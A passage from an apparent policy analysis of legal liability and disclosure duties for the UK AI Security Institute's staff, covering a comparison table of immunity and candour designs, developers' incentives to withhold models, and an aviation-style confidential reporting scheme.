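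The other offence, breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury, is one of two that would replace the common-law crime of misconduct in public office. It follows a 2020 Law Commission proposal, under which officials commit the offence if they recklessly breach a duty they know comes with their post. AISI's staff have no statutory duty to prevent deaths, so a prosecution for keeping quiet seems unlikely. But if Parliament gave officials at a new AI regulator such a duty, they could face charges like Matsumura's even if the regulator was immune from paying damages. Parliament would need to consider the two laws together.

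The next table shows how each design would apply to four possible failures by the institute. It assumes that ordinary negligence law would otherwise allow a claim, and leaves out claims under the Human Rights Act.

| Design | Staff forget to warn | Staff decide to wait, with good reasons | Staff carelessly reassure the public | The institute's test damages hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity except for bad faith | No damages | No damages | No damages | No damages, unless the statute excludes testing |
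| Liability for gross fault | Damages if the failure was extreme | No damages | Damages only in an extreme case | Damages if the safeguards were grossly inadequate |
| Duty to decide and record, without damages | Breach of the duty; a court can order a decision | No breach | No breach unless the duty covers public statements | No breach unless the duty covers testing |
| Candour bill | Staff must disclose the failure to an inquiry or inquest | Staff must disclose their reasons | Disclosure; a crime only if seriously improper | Staff must disclose what happened |

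### Whether developers would stop cooperating

All these designs assume that the evaluator has access to the model. If every serious finding led to a warning or a public report, a developer might refuse to share its model with AISI, provide a version with stronger safeguards than the one it planned to sell, or stop helping AISI's staff run difficult tests. This concern is realistic because developers have already withheld models from AISI even without a duty to warn or publish.

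The US government protects people who voluntarily report aviation safety problems and still uses what it learns. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others. It removes the names and sends alerts to people who can fix the hazard. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AISI could similarly tell hospitals what to repair without naming the developer, at least until the model was on sale.

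Parliament could also make access compulsory, as the MPs' committee recommends and as EU law already does. A developer could then no longer escape a duty to warn by refusing to take part. Compulsion would be less effective against an American company if the White House had asked it to withhold its models, because the company might prefer to delay its British release. Compulsion also cannot guarantee the informal help from a developer's engineers that makes a test useful. If the evaluator could choose which models to test, it could still avoid awkward findings by not testing some of them, so it would need a duty to use its power to demand access.
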